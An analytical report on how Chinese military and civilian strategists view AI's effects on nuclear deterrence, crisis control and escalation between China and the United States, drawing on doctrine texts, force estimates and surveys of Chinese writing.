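# Chinese strategists on AI, escalation and the survival of China's nuclear deterrent

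## China's nuclear deterrent and the people who write about it

For about a decade, Chinese military officers, university scholars and think-tank researchers have been writing about what artificial intelligence (AI) could do to a crisis between nuclear powers, especially one between China and the United States. Some worry that AI will speed up a confrontation until nobody can control it. Many also worry that AI will help the American military find Chinese missiles and submarines, and so take away China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Their arguments build on older ideas about deterrence and on the history of China's nuclear force, which stayed very small for decades and has grown quickly since about 2020.

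### No first use and the second strike

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964. At the same time, its government promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, and never to use them, or threaten to, against countries that have none. The no-first-use pledge is still policy. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, a survey by researchers at the Federation of American Scientists (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), quotes the current official wording, which rules out first use "at any time and under any circumstances".

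The pledge fits what Chinese leaders have wanted nuclear weapons for. Drawing on Chinese military texts and interviews with military and civilian experts, Cunningham and Fravel (2015) found in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* that leaders from Mao Zedong to Xi Jinping wanted the weapons to deter a nuclear attack and to stop other powers from coercing China with nuclear threats, never to win a war. The military textbooks they read describe only one kind of nuclear operation, a counterstrike after China has suffered a nuclear attack.

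Cunningham and Fravel found that China was deliberately leaving some doubt about whether its no-first-use pledge would hold if the United States attacked Chinese nuclear forces with conventional weapons. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese officials have said privately in the past that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons in that case. Kaufman and Waidelich (2023) studied about four dozen Chinese texts in *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence*, written for the American research organization CNA. They describe a small but persistent debate over whether no first use will always be enough, though the vast majority want to keep it. The same doubt about the pledge would apply if an AI system guided conventional missiles onto Chinese nuclear launchers.

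A country that has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first needs to be sure it can retaliate after a nuclear attack. This ability, called second-strike capability, depends on survivability, the likelihood that enough weapons and the means to command them outlast the enemy's first strike. A hundred missiles in the open at known bases could be less useful for retaliation than ten that nobody can find. Strategists use "counterforce" to mean attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities, and a small arsenal in known places is the easiest target for such attacks.

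Li Bin, an arms-control specialist at Tsinghua University, explains in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* that China acquired long-range nuclear weapons in the 1980s but kept so few that it could hardly be sure any would survive an attack. The government therefore kept the number secret, a practice he calls "quantitative ambiguity." An American planner who knew of twenty missiles, for example, could not tell whether satellites had missed others, and a single missed missile might destroy a city.

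American estimates suggest that the secrecy worked. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the Chinese stockpile at between 150 and 360 warheads and projected more than 800 by 1994, a projection that turned out to be badly wrong. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, but in 2020 the Pentagon announced a figure in the low 200s.

Li writes that once American detection improved, it was no longer enough for China to hide how many weapons it had. China turned to missiles carried on trucks and submarines. Cunningham and Fravel judged that by the mid-2000s, when China deployed long-range road-mobile missiles with solid fuel, it was close to the assured retaliation it had sought since 1964. Crews can fire solid-fuel missiles without a lengthy fueling operation. A mobile missile's protection depends on keeping its location secret, and that location changes by the hour. This is a large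 part of why Chinese writers worry so much about machines that sort through satellite images quickly.

### The force in 2026

Kristensen and colleagues estimated in July 2026 that China has about 620 nuclear warheads. The figures below come from their table, *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026*, with the entries for individual missile types added together.

| Part of the force | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
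| Long-range missiles in silos (DF-5, DF-31B) | 343 | 221 |
| Long-range missiles on trucks (DF-31A/AG, DF-41) | 132 | 188 |
| Intermediate-range missiles on trucks (DF-26) | 300 | 100 |
| Missiles on six Jin-class submarines (JL-3) | 72 | 72 |
| Bombers (H-6N) | 20 | 20 |
| Warheads for weapons not yet in service | – | 19 |
| Total | 867 | 620 |

The newest part of China's deterrent is its silos. Since 2020 China has been building three fields in its northern deserts, at Yumen (120 silos), Hami (110) and Yulin (90), and it is adding 30 silos for older liquid-fuel missiles in the mountains farther south and east. Anyone who buys satellite pictures can count the silos, but outsiders can't see which ones hold missiles. The Pentagon says that China has probably loaded more than 100. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, puts the number in the hundreds by January 2026,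 according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* (2026). Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial satellite companies and found no widespread loading, though they grant that it may have happened out of view. Quantitative ambiguity seems to have returned, now over how many silos are loaded.

The truck-mounted missiles rely on the older way of surviving an attack, with crews able to shelter in tunnels across large mountain areas. Kristensen and colleagues consider it impossible, even for a large nuclear power, to stop China from retaliating with at least some of them. Li doesn't exactly dispute this, but it doesn't reassure him much. He argues that an American first strike would destroy most Chinese weapons, and a small number of missile interceptors would then have to deal only with the few that were left.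 They disagree over how many surviving weapons are enough, and nobody outside a few war-planning staffs can put a number on that.

China's six Type 094 missile submarines are based on Hainan, the island at the country's southern tip, and carry twelve missiles each. Their weaknesses are noise and missile range. By one 2016 estimate, the first boats were about a hundred times louder than the quietest American or Russian ones, though later boats are probably quieter. Their JL-3 missile has a range of roughly 10,000 kilometers and can't reach the continental United States from the South China Sea. It can reach the northwestern states from northern Chinese waters, but a submarine would have to sail out past northeastern Japan to hit Washington, D.C. Kristensen and colleagues expect China to keep the boats in a protected area close to home during a war. The Pentagon describes their patrols as "near-continuous",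 but satellite images from 8 March 2026 show all six in port or at the shipyard.

In peacetime, the Chinese military stores nearly all its nuclear warheads apart from their launchers, under the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces. Perhaps 34 warheads were on launchers in January 2026. In April 2026, China told other governments that its forces keep a "moderate level of alert" and raise it on the Commission's order when the country comes under nuclear threat. The Pentagon believes that China is moving toward launch on warning, which means retaliating after it detects an attack but before the incoming warheads land.

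China has never published its warhead numbers, so the latest official estimate is American. In its December 2025 report to Congress, the Pentagon wrote that the stockpile "remained in the low 600s through 2024" (quoted in Schneider, 2026, *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*). It noted that production had slowed but still expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. This was still the newest official figure in November 2026, when El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026) compared it with about 3,700 warheads in the American military stockpile and 4,400 in the Russian one.

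The official and independent figures agree closely, but they are less independent of each other than they appear. Kristensen and colleagues estimate warheads from the launchers they count, and they say they can reproduce the Pentagon's total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to silos that they have not seen anyone load. SIPRI's estimate, also about 620, is not a separate assessment, because the researchers who write SIPRI's chapter are summarizing their own estimates from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the magazine that publishes the Federation's survey.

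Schneider thinks the Pentagon habitually underestimates China's nuclear buildup. He quotes the general then leading US Strategic Command, who said in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made". That is fair for the last few years, though the forecasts of 1984 and 1999 were too high. On SIPRI's figures, China added about 20 warheads in 2025. To pass 1,000 by 2030, it would need to add about 75 to 95 a year. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads, but it would need to produce more to go far beyond that.

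None of this settles why the force is growing. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) argues from Chinese sources that the force's size has always followed the leaders' judgment of who the main adversary is.

### What "strategic stability" means

Chinese writers on AI and nuclear weapons frame most of their arguments around strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear rivals have no strong reason to strike first (crisis stability) or to race for more arms (arms-race stability). American strategists such as Thomas Schelling developed the idea during the Cold War. Li's 2006 textbook on arms control is one source Chinese scholars still use for definitions.

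Crisis stability is higher when countries in a crisis have less incentive to strike first. If two hostile countries each keep all their nuclear missiles on a single open base, either can destroy the other's missiles by firing first and may lose its own by waiting. A false rumor of attack could then start a war. If both countries move their missiles onto submarines that the other cannot find, neither has that reason to hurry.

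Arms-race stability is greater when countries have less incentive to enlarge or improve their arsenals. Suppose one country expects twenty of its missiles to survive an attack, and its rival builds interceptors that can stop twenty. The first country will want more missiles, and then the rival may well want more interceptors. Li says that American missile defense alarms Chinese experts more than any other program, for roughly this reason.

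The two parts can conflict. More Chinese missiles could make a crisis safer, because fewer people on either side would believe a first strike could work, but they could also speed up an arms race. Li makes the first point, writing that China's nuclear growth generally helps stability. He thinks Americans who object to it have grown used to superiority.

Chinese authors also hold that stability does not require equal numbers of weapons. Kaufman and Waidelich found them describing the relationship with the United States as "asymmetric strategic stability," in which one side has far more weapons but neither can prevent the other from retaliating. This works only if the stronger side does nothing to undermine the weaker side's second strike; otherwise, the weaker side has to build up its forces. Li adds that the United States has never decided whether to accept such a relationship with China.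 Chinese confidence in it has also declined. Cunningham and Fravel, writing in 2015, were struck by how relaxed Chinese strategists were about nuclear escalation, but the texts that Kaufman and Waidelich read, mostly from 2017 to 2022, show growing concern that new technology is weakening this stability.

### Three Chinese approaches

Chinese scholars do not all use the term in this sense, which causes confusion. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (roughly, "The impact of AI in American armaments on China–US strategic stability"), Ding and Jiang (2025) sort the Chinese and foreign literature into three approaches, a scheme they credit to a 2022 article by Cai Cuihong and Dai Liting.

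The nuclear approach comes from the Cold War. It focuses on preventing a first strike and restraining an arms race, and it covers nuclear forces and whatever directly affects them, such as missile defense. Ding and Jiang think its users have paid too little attention to new technology. The wider military approach adds space weapons, cyberweapons and hypersonic missiles, on the view that these can upset stability by themselves. Ding and Jiang respond that none of them has the political and psychological weight of nuclear weapons or could create a similar balance of deterrence. The third approach, "compound" strategic stability, includes economic interdependence, cultural exchange, political trust, crisis management and the international environment. They find it broad but loosely put together, and they point out that nearly everyone who uses it still includes nuclear weapons.

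Ding and Jiang choose the nuclear approach and add AI to it as a new variable. This is sensible for their question, because they are concerned with how AI might affect missiles, submarines and the people who command them, and the older theory already covers all three.

Li divides the field into two schools. The "holistic" school, which he associates with Men Honghua of Tongji University, treats nuclear weapons as one factor among many and corresponds to the compound approach. The "reductionist" school, in which he places himself and the military scholar Lu Yin, considers only the incentives to attack and to arm. He says the holistic view has wide influence among international-relations academics and foreign-policy practitioners, while the reductionists have a narrower academic following but often take part in nuclear dialogues with foreigners. The Chinese participants whom American nuclear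 experts meet may therefore use more American vocabulary than China's wider foreign-policy community does. A Chinese diplomat who holds the holistic view could mean it literally when saying that trade sanctions damage strategic stability.

### Who writes, and how much a text counts for

Uniformed scholars work mainly at three institutions of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The Academy of Military Sciences develops doctrine. The National Defense University, where Lu Yin has worked, educates senior officers. The National University of Defense Technology trains the military's engineers and computer scientists. It also employs people who write about strategy, such as Xu Nengwu, who co-wrote a 2014 article on space deterrence that Ding and Jiang cite.

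Among civilian institutions, Fudan University in Shanghai is prominent, and Jiang Tianjiao works at its development institute. Ding Yi is an assistant researcher at the Shanghai University of Political Science and Law, and Li teaches at Tsinghua. A center for AI safety and governance at Peking University translated the survey of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) that Ding and Jiang use for their technical definitions. Much of the other civilian writing comes from state think tanks. Guo Xiaobing of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations attacked the American Golden Dome missile-defense plan in 2025 as a threat to global strategic stability. The journal that published Ding and Jiang's article belongs to the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies.

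Government papers carry the most authority because they commit the state. They include the defense white papers, China's reports to the conferences that review the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a 2021 position paper on military AI that calls for human control of weapons. These papers give little detail. China did not officially describe its nuclear strategy until its 2006 defense white paper, forty-two years after its first nuclear test.

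The Academy of Military Sciences published the *Science of Military Strategy* in 1987, 2001 and 2013. Cunningham and Fravel call it an authoritative assessment by the department that develops doctrine, but not an official statement of Chinese strategy. The *Science of Military Strategy* and the National Defense University's book of the same title describe the military's ideas about subjects such as war control, which means steering a conflict toward political aims.

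Signed articles in the *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, rank well below that. Officers use them to argue about intelligentized warfare, the Chinese military's name for war in which AI shapes sensing, decision and strike. Publication shows that the editors found an argument acceptable, but not that any commander has adopted it. Ding and Jiang take their account of "intelligentized operations" from one such article, by Shen Shoulin and Zhang Guoning, from March 2018.

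Articles in academic and think-tank journals have the least official weight. State money often pays for them, and a Shanghai city research program on AI in American nuclear forces funded Ding and Jiang, but a grant shows only that the funder is interested in the question. Yet most of the detailed argument appears in these articles. Su and Yuan (2023) collected official documents and analysts' writing for the European Leadership Network in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*. The official documents they present deal with military AI in general, while the passages on AI in nuclear forces come from analysts.

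Those analysts may know little about their own country's plans. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, wrote in May 2026 that many top officials and experts in China are uninformed about the government's nuclear strategy, according to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*. Ding and Jiang's article lends this some support. They give no figure for China's warheads, and they name the DF-17, a hypersonic missile, in a passage on platforms that might carry nuclear weapons. The state news agency report they cite presents the DF-17 as a conventional missile, and Kristensen and colleagues leave it out of their nuclear count for lack of evidence.

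The same authors are well read on American forces, largely through American sources. Their theory comes from Schelling, Bernard Brodie, Albert Wohlstetter and Robert Jervis as well as from Li. Their passage on how AI is entering American nuclear forces cites only English-language sources: the Associated Press, Reuters, the *Washington Post*, defense trade sites and a bill in Congress. They rely on a 2015 article by two American scholars, Austin Long and Brendan Green, for the claim that the United States can track mobile missiles with sensors that stealth drones drop in secret. Su and Yuan found that officers draw on Western work too, with two PLA analysts following a 2019 article by the Western scholar James Johnson when they set out the uses of AI in the nuclear field.

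Americans who read these texts to learn what China fears will therefore sometimes be reading arguments that came from the United States. The texts are still evidence of concern, since Chinese authors choose which American claims to repeat and whom to warn with them. They are much weaker evidence that the technology works as described, because a Chinese article that cites Reuters on a secret Pentagon program has no information about the program beyond what Reuters had.

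## Chinese military theory on controlling a war

Chinese officers had a theory of how to control a confrontation, called war control, long before they wrote about AI. Under this theory, a government tries to prevent crises that would hurt it, manages those that break out, limits a war once fighting begins, and ends it on terms that suit its political aims. In *War Control*, Burgess Laird reviewed PLA writings from 2008 onward. He concluded that the subject had become a major one for authoritative Chinese strategists, according to CNAS (2017), the Washington think tank that published the report. CNA studied more than two dozen PLA writings on conventional war and found that higher authorities have given the PLA the essential mission of controlling crisis and conflict.

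### From prevention to a favorable ending

*Science of Military Strategy (2020 Ed.) Chapter 7* (2020), from a PLA National Defense University textbook for senior officers, gives a detailed account of how to handle a crisis. It defines a military crisis as a dangerous state of affairs between nations or political groups that may lead to armed conflict or war. A crisis in this sense threatens a major strategic interest, leaves leaders little time to decide and communicate, and could well get out of control.

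They consider preventing a crisis more important than skill in handling one. Over the years, a government can build ties with major powers through military exchanges and arms control. It can also set up hotlines, emergency consultations and special envoys with the countries it is most likely to clash with. As a crisis approaches, staffs look for weak warning signs, write several contingency plans based on worst-case assumptions, and rehearse them in war games and computer simulations. The theorists admit that a plan will often look quite different from the actual crisis, but they still want plans prepared because choosing among them takes less time than starting from nothing.

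Suppose a Chinese fighter and an American reconnaissance plane collide, as happened near Hainan in April 2001. Under the textbook's procedure, Chinese officers would gather intelligence on American public opinion, the US military and how the president's circle makes decisions. They would then judge whether the collision was accidental or planned, set an objective, choose the plan that best serves it, and revise that plan as events unfold. Leaders may raise the objective if things go well and should lower or abandon it if things go badly. Meanwhile, they would try to contain the crisis by confining the dispute to the collision itself, discouraging other countries from getting involved, and matching the strength of the response to what the objective requires.

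The chapter covers armed clashes, which it calls "quasi-wars", but not full-scale war. Chinese strategists call controlling a war already under way "war situation control". They appear optimistic that planning and technology will let Beijing steer "informationized local wars", according to *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024). These are limited regional wars that rely heavily on networked sensors and communications.

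The university's authors also warn officers not to stand down from a crisis until they are sure the calm is real. They say the two sides should bargain and trade benefits, and China should step down at the pace the situation actually eases, making sure its opponent doesn't misread a gesture of goodwill. They want the crisis to end at the moment that is best for China.

### How this differs from escalation management

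American strategists usually speak of escalation management, a narrower idea that means keeping a conflict from crossing thresholds that would make it much larger or more dangerous. RAND researchers wrote in a study for the US Air Force that American strategic thinkers had paid little attention to escalation since the end of the Cold War, when war between nuclear superpowers came to seem unlikely. Chinese officers have written a great deal about escalation since 2008.

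Kamphausen (2023), in *China's Military Decision-making in Times of Crisis and Conflict*, writes that Washington uses dialogue and crisis mechanisms to try to restore the situation before a crisis, while Beijing may prefer to use the instability to change it. This is an American reading of Chinese conduct, from a conference cohosted by the US Indo-Pacific Command's China group, and it may exaggerate the contrast. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* points out that military doctrine in both countries stresses keeping the initiative and often assumes that commanders can control escalation.

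### Crises as opportunities

The PLA National Defense University authors treat risk and opportunity as two aspects of the same situation. Because a crisis could turn into war, each side has a reason to reveal its bottom line and find out its opponent's, and they may reach a compromise that neither would have accepted before. Their examples are the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Suez Crisis and several Taiwan crises, all of which they argue ended in some new strategic balance.

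One of their four methods for handling a crisis is to "guide" it toward a benefit. A government might use the disorder to do something that would normally be risky, or carry out an old plan while its rivals are less alert. It might also redirect political pressure at home. The authors say the United States used the attacks of September 11, 2001, to station troops in Central Asia and the Middle East. They count China's December 2008 decision to send warships on escort duty off Somalia as a similar success. The Somali case is mild, since China gained experience far from home without taking anything from another state.

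The authors prefer a peaceful settlement, but if threats fail, they advise "moderate" combat to deter the enemy further, so that a small battle prevents a large war. Bresnick finds a similar idea in official PLA guidance from 2013, apparently the Academy of Military Sciences' edition of the *Science of Military Strategy*, which presents measured escalation as a useful way to reach political objectives. Kamphausen goes further, writing that Chinese scholars believe escalation is "often the only way to resolve a crisis". He cites only a 2018 article by Chen Xiancai on the Taiwan Strait, which is weak evidence for what Chinese scholars in general believe.

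The 2020 textbook shows plenty of restraint. It describes crisis handling as essentially the art of compromise, warns that careless use of ultimatums and blockades can corner an opponent, and says complete victory is hard to achieve.

It is harder to say whether crises have benefited China. The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss* counts nine major political-military crises between China and the United States since 1949. It argues that the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 helped lay the groundwork for China's military buildup over the following decades. If so, the crisis did help change the balance, as the textbook would predict, but largely through years of rearmament afterward rather than through a bargain made at the time.

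### What the confidence rests on

*PRC Views On Controlling Escalation In A Conflict* (Kaufman, 2023) surveys two decades of Chinese civilian and military writing and finds a shared confidence that a country with the right tools and conditions can control escalation. According to Kaufman, PLA planners dislike uncertainty more than risk, and believe they can forecast and calculate how a crisis will unfold, evaluate every possible course of action, and eliminate human error by systematic, quantitative methods.

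Controlling a war depends on good information. The university's authors call intelligence the prerequisite for handling a crisis and want officers to study even the personal decision-making history of foreign leaders. They also warn officers not to mistake an isolated incident for a deliberate plan, a mistake that is hard to avoid in practice. American officials have always called the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade an accident, but Kamphausen writes that Beijing still believes it was deliberate.

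Control also requires a central command that can limit what its forces do. The textbook says the military must always serve political needs, and it calls for decision-makers, intelligence agencies and think tanks to work within one mechanism. Xi has concentrated military authority in himself, partly through the reforms of 2015–16. This may make it easier to hold forces to a limit, but it could also delay urgent decisions that have to wait for one person.

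Finally, leaders need time to send signals, read the replies and adjust. The authors define a crisis partly by how little time it leaves, so they ask for quick decisions and allow officers to carry out several steps of the procedure at once. They also expect planners to simplify or skip more steps in a more intense crisis. Their careful procedure is therefore easiest to follow in a slow crisis, when mistakes are also easier to correct.

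### Less confidence about nuclear war

Bresnick reports that Chinese military theorists are less sure that Beijing could control nuclear escalation than conventional escalation. The literature offers little to check this against. CNA's study of escalation control left out nuclear war, and the 2020 crisis chapter mentions nuclear danger only in referring to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Bresnick's finding can be consistent with the relaxed attitude toward nuclear escalation that Cunningham and Fravel noticed in 2015, because someone can think a nuclear war is very unlikely and still doubt that anyone could limit it once it began.

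Bresnick also thinks that Chinese writing on war situation control has become more cautious in recent years. Kaufman and Waidelich found that some Chinese authors worry that new technologies make it hard to tell a first strike from a retaliatory one, and therefore to know which side escalated. A cyberattack that disables a satellite network, for example, could be an opening blow or a reply to an earlier intrusion that nobody announced. Chinese authors also worry that space and cyber weapons favor whoever moves first, which would weaken crisis stability.

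The change is uneven. The 2020 textbook still states that the parties to a crisis "can always find a balance of interests through bargaining". Kaufman's survey, which covers a longer period than the one she wrote with Waidelich, still describes confidence as the common view.

### The unanswered calls of 2023

In early 2023, a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States, and an American fighter shot it down off the Atlantic coast. The US government called it a spy balloon, while China said it was a civilian airship that the wind had blown off course. Lloyd Austin, then the US secretary of defense, called his Chinese counterpart, but China did not take the call.

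The textbook from three years earlier advises the opposite. It says governments should generally keep channels open except in extreme circumstances, and that "the more dangerous the moment, the more important it is to maintain effective communication". A balloon would not normally count as an extreme circumstance.

American officials see the refusal as part of a pattern. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended several channels, including talks between theater commanders and meetings on maritime safety. In June 2023, it turned down an American offer of a direct military line. Senior US officials whom Bresnick quotes believe that China combines risky maneuvers near American forces with a refusal to use these channels "to coerce a change in lawful U.S. operational activity". The two militaries reopened communication late in 2023.

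China's defense ministry said at the time that it declined the call because the United States, by shooting down the airship, had not created a proper atmosphere for military talks. According to Kamphausen, Beijing also objects to hotlines more broadly because it suspects that such "guardrails" make American military operations near China look legitimate, and it wants those operations to stop. In its view, there would be no problem to manage if American forces stayed out of the waters inside the first island chain, which runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines.

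This broader objection explains the suspended talks of 2022 better than it explains the balloon call, because the balloon was Chinese and the airspace was American. China may have meant its silence as a protest, as the ministry's statement suggests. The minister may also have been unable to speak until the leadership had agreed on what to say. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

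The textbook allows some silence, since it advises officers to plan carefully when and how much they disclose. But it also says a key step in any crisis is judging whether an incident was accidental or planned. By refusing the call, the Chinese military withheld its own explanation from the Americans who had to make that judgment. Nobody was hurt and the incident passed, so it is weak evidence of what China would do after an exchange of fire. It is still a reason to doubt that Chinese leaders will keep talking in a crisis just because their own textbook recommends it.

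### Where AI puts the theory under strain

AI could help planners apply parts of this theory. Those who hope to forecast a crisis and eliminate human error would have good reason to want software that sorts intelligence and compares courses of action faster than a staff can. But the software could also give them false confidence in a bad forecast, or make decisions that the central command would not have approved.

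AI most strains the assumption that leaders will have time to act. Most of the more than 50 Chinese articles that Bresnick reviewed warn that faster operations and the delegation of decisions to machines could make a conflict spiral out of control. Better intelligence does little for a leader who receives it after automated systems have responded, and a central command can't hold back an attack that is over before anyone there hears of it. The balloon took days to cross the United States, so a missed phone call did little harm. In a clash between automated air defenses and drones, several exchanges of fire could take place before a minister reached the phone. To avoid haste, the textbook recommends preparing plans in advance, but it also says to expect real crises to differ from the plans, and AI would leave officers less time to notice the difference.

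## Escalation at machine speed and loss of human control

Chinese writers who worry about the speed of AI-assisted war usually argue in three steps, each with less evidence behind it than the last. First, AI shortens the time between seeing a target and firing at it. Second, officers who have less time rely on the machine's judgment and come to trust it too much. Third, the other country's officers do the same, and the two forces then attack each other faster than their leaders can learn what is happening and stop it.

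Suppose an American drone turns toward a reef that China holds in the South China Sea. Chinese software classifies the turn as an attack run and recommends jamming the drone. The duty officer has only a few seconds to decide, and he agrees because the software has been right all month. On a nearby American ship, another program classifies the jamming as the start of a missile attack and recommends destroying the jammer. An officer there agrees too. Within five minutes, Chinese soldiers have been killed before either president has heard about the drone.

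### From faster targeting to a runaway fight

Ding and Jiang give the fullest account of the first two steps. They start from the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), an American military term for the cycle a force repeats in combat. AI could speed up every part of it. Software can sort satellite and drone images, and they say it can project in seconds how a battle might unfold, which takes a staff days. AI could also let a force work on many targets at once and change its choices midway, instead of taking each target through a fixed series of steps. Ding and Jiang expect the side that senses, decides and acts faster to have a large advantage, which gives them as much reason to want this speed as to fear it.

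American officials have promised to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must confirm any decision to use nuclear weapons. Ding and Jiang doubt that this protects much, because that person will inevitably depend on what the AI system reports. A commander in a crisis must decide quickly under great stress, while the software can process far more information and is unaffected by stress. Ding and Jiang expect commanders to give up part of their authority to keep pace.

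They also expect commanders to trust the software more than it deserves. Following a 2015 chapter by the American scholar Patricia Hardré, they write that people resent betrayal by another person more than failure by a machine. Users stop checking results that look fine and assume that the old system's safety checks have carried over to the new one. For example, a radar crew that used to phone a second station before reporting an aircraft may assume that the new program has already compared the two radars.

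Once commanders depend on the system, they are likely to act on its mistakes. Ding and Jiang worry about thin training data, enemy deception and the attitudes of the system's builders. Engineers working during a rivalry with China could build in the assumption that Chinese moves are hostile, which would make the system recommend attack more readily. Ding and Jiang don't name a system in which this has happened.

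Ding and Jiang write almost entirely about American AI, so the Chinese military hardly appears in their account of escalation. An earlier report by Zhu Rongsheng, then an assistant researcher at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, treats escalation more clearly as two-sided. In *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* (2021; roughly, "The challenges of military AI and how China and the United States could respond together"), Zhu wrote that states rely on machines to gain time, or just to react quickly enough, and that a crisis can then spiral faster than people can respond. He borrowed the term "hyperwar" from John Allen, a retired American general, and Darrell West, who had warned in 2020 that hyperwar could make confrontations in the South China Sea unmanageable.

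Zhu also described a wargame in which Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND gave China and the United States large numbers of unmanned weapons in East Asia. On a fast battlefield with little communication, both sides lost control of the crisis and ended up in a local war. The game makes a spiral easier to imagine, but it can't show how likely one is, because a game's designers choose how fast the weapons move and how easily the sides can talk.

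### How many Chinese experts share the worry

Most of the evidence on Chinese strategists' views of AI and escalation comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In 2020 it published a survey of 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defense-industry engineers and academics at leading Chinese universities. These experts believed that AI would undermine strategic stability. Their most common arguments were that AI could raise the risk of miscalculation or escalation and reduce a country's ability to retaliate.

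They were particularly concerned that American AI could overwhelm Chinese air defenses, expose Chinese command systems or leave China less time to respond to an attack. They had in mind an American anti-ship missile that uses AI, software that finds and exploits weaknesses in computer networks, and programs that help commanders make decisions. The survey also found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. CSET compared this to the Cold War "missile gap", when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

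Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at the center, followed with two pieces of work in 2024. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, he read 130 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI. People at the PLA or its universities wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defense industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. The other 11 came from company or ministry researchers or from writers with no stated affiliation. Many of the writers worried that untrustworthy AI could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or hit their own side. Because Bresnick chose articles that discuss obstacles, they are probably more pessimistic than the literature as a whole.

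In a September 2024 essay that deals more directly with escalation, Bresnick reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future warfare, most by people who work for the PLA or the defense industry. The writers worried about faster operations, the delegation of decisions to machines, and complex AI systems whose behavior nobody could explain or predict. They also worried that AI-driven attack and defense in cyberspace could spread into a wider conflict, and they thought AI would make a conventional clash more likely to turn nuclear.

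Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology wrote that large-scale military use of AI will "further increase the uncertainty and uncontrollability of crisis outbreaks and escalations". Scholars affiliated with the PLA Air Force wrote that AI systems will "aggravate the uncontrollable degree" of crises. Neither passage gives the size of the increase or a baseline for comparison.

Bresnick writes of "the vast majority" of the scholars without giving counts, and says that almost every paper that touched on AI's role in escalation predicted it would make spirals harder to control. This agreement is less striking than it sounds, because someone who thought AI made no difference to escalation would have had little reason to write about it. He also warns that none of these articles is authoritative PLA guidance, and sees no sign that Beijing will soon change how it handles military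 crises.

The 2020 survey and Bresnick's essay reach very similar conclusions, but they are not fully independent, because researchers at the same center wrote both and drew on the same kinds of authors. Still, they show that the worry goes back to the 2010s and is common among people who work on Chinese weapons.

The same community is also eager for military AI. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, has called it a "rare opportunity" to overtake rivals, and the articles in Bresnick's larger set express high expectations for faster sensing and decisions. Ding and Jiang warn about American AI but recommend that China strengthen its own. An officer can consistently believe that a fast war is dangerous and that losing one is worse, so the worry alone is unlikely to slow adoption.

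### What it means to lose control

When Chinese strategists say that a war could become uncontrollable, they can mean quite different failures, and a measure that prevents one may not prevent another.

A weapon may do something its operators didn't expect. In the reef example, the Chinese system might jam the drone before the officer has agreed. Some writers in Bresnick's review fear this because engineers often can't explain why an AI system produced a given result. They also expect that competing countries will field systems before testing them properly. Others warn that autonomous systems could push the two sides toward "infinite escalation". A military can do a lot to reduce this risk on its own by testing more, keeping some weapons under direct control and making sure it can switch the rest off.

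Even when nothing has malfunctioned, a commander may approve whatever the machine proposes, so that a person makes the decision only on paper. Ding and Jiang's example is Lavender, an AI system that Israel used to analyze and mark suspected targets for its bombing of Gaza. They cite a 2024 report by the journalist Yuval Abraham in *+972 Magazine*, in which operators said they contributed almost nothing beyond approval and treated nearly all of the system's outputs as if they were human decisions.

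These accounts come from some operators in one campaign against an enemy with no comparable AI. They support the claim that people can approve targets without really judging them, and suggest that this can happen even without pressure to keep up with an enemy's AI. They are weaker evidence about a leader deciding on a nuclear strike, who would be making one enormous choice rather than working through a long list of targets.

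In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) collects older evidence of the same habit, which psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a monitoring task an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those participants did worse than the ones without it. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its bad advice even when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews fired on their own side after relying too heavily on a system that was supposed to tell friend from foe. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn also found that people with a little knowledge of AI are more prone to automation bias than people who know it well. Training should therefore help, but a military in a hurry may not want to take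 the time for it.

Two militaries' systems may also drive each other to escalate. In the reef example, the clash could grow even if the Chinese and American programs both worked as their builders intended and the officers read every recommendation carefully, because each program responds to what the other just did. Singer, an American writer on military technology, points out in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that no government will reveal what its military AI can really do. He expects two such systems to meet for the first time in a live confrontation. Neither military can test that interaction on its own, because it doesn't have the other's software.

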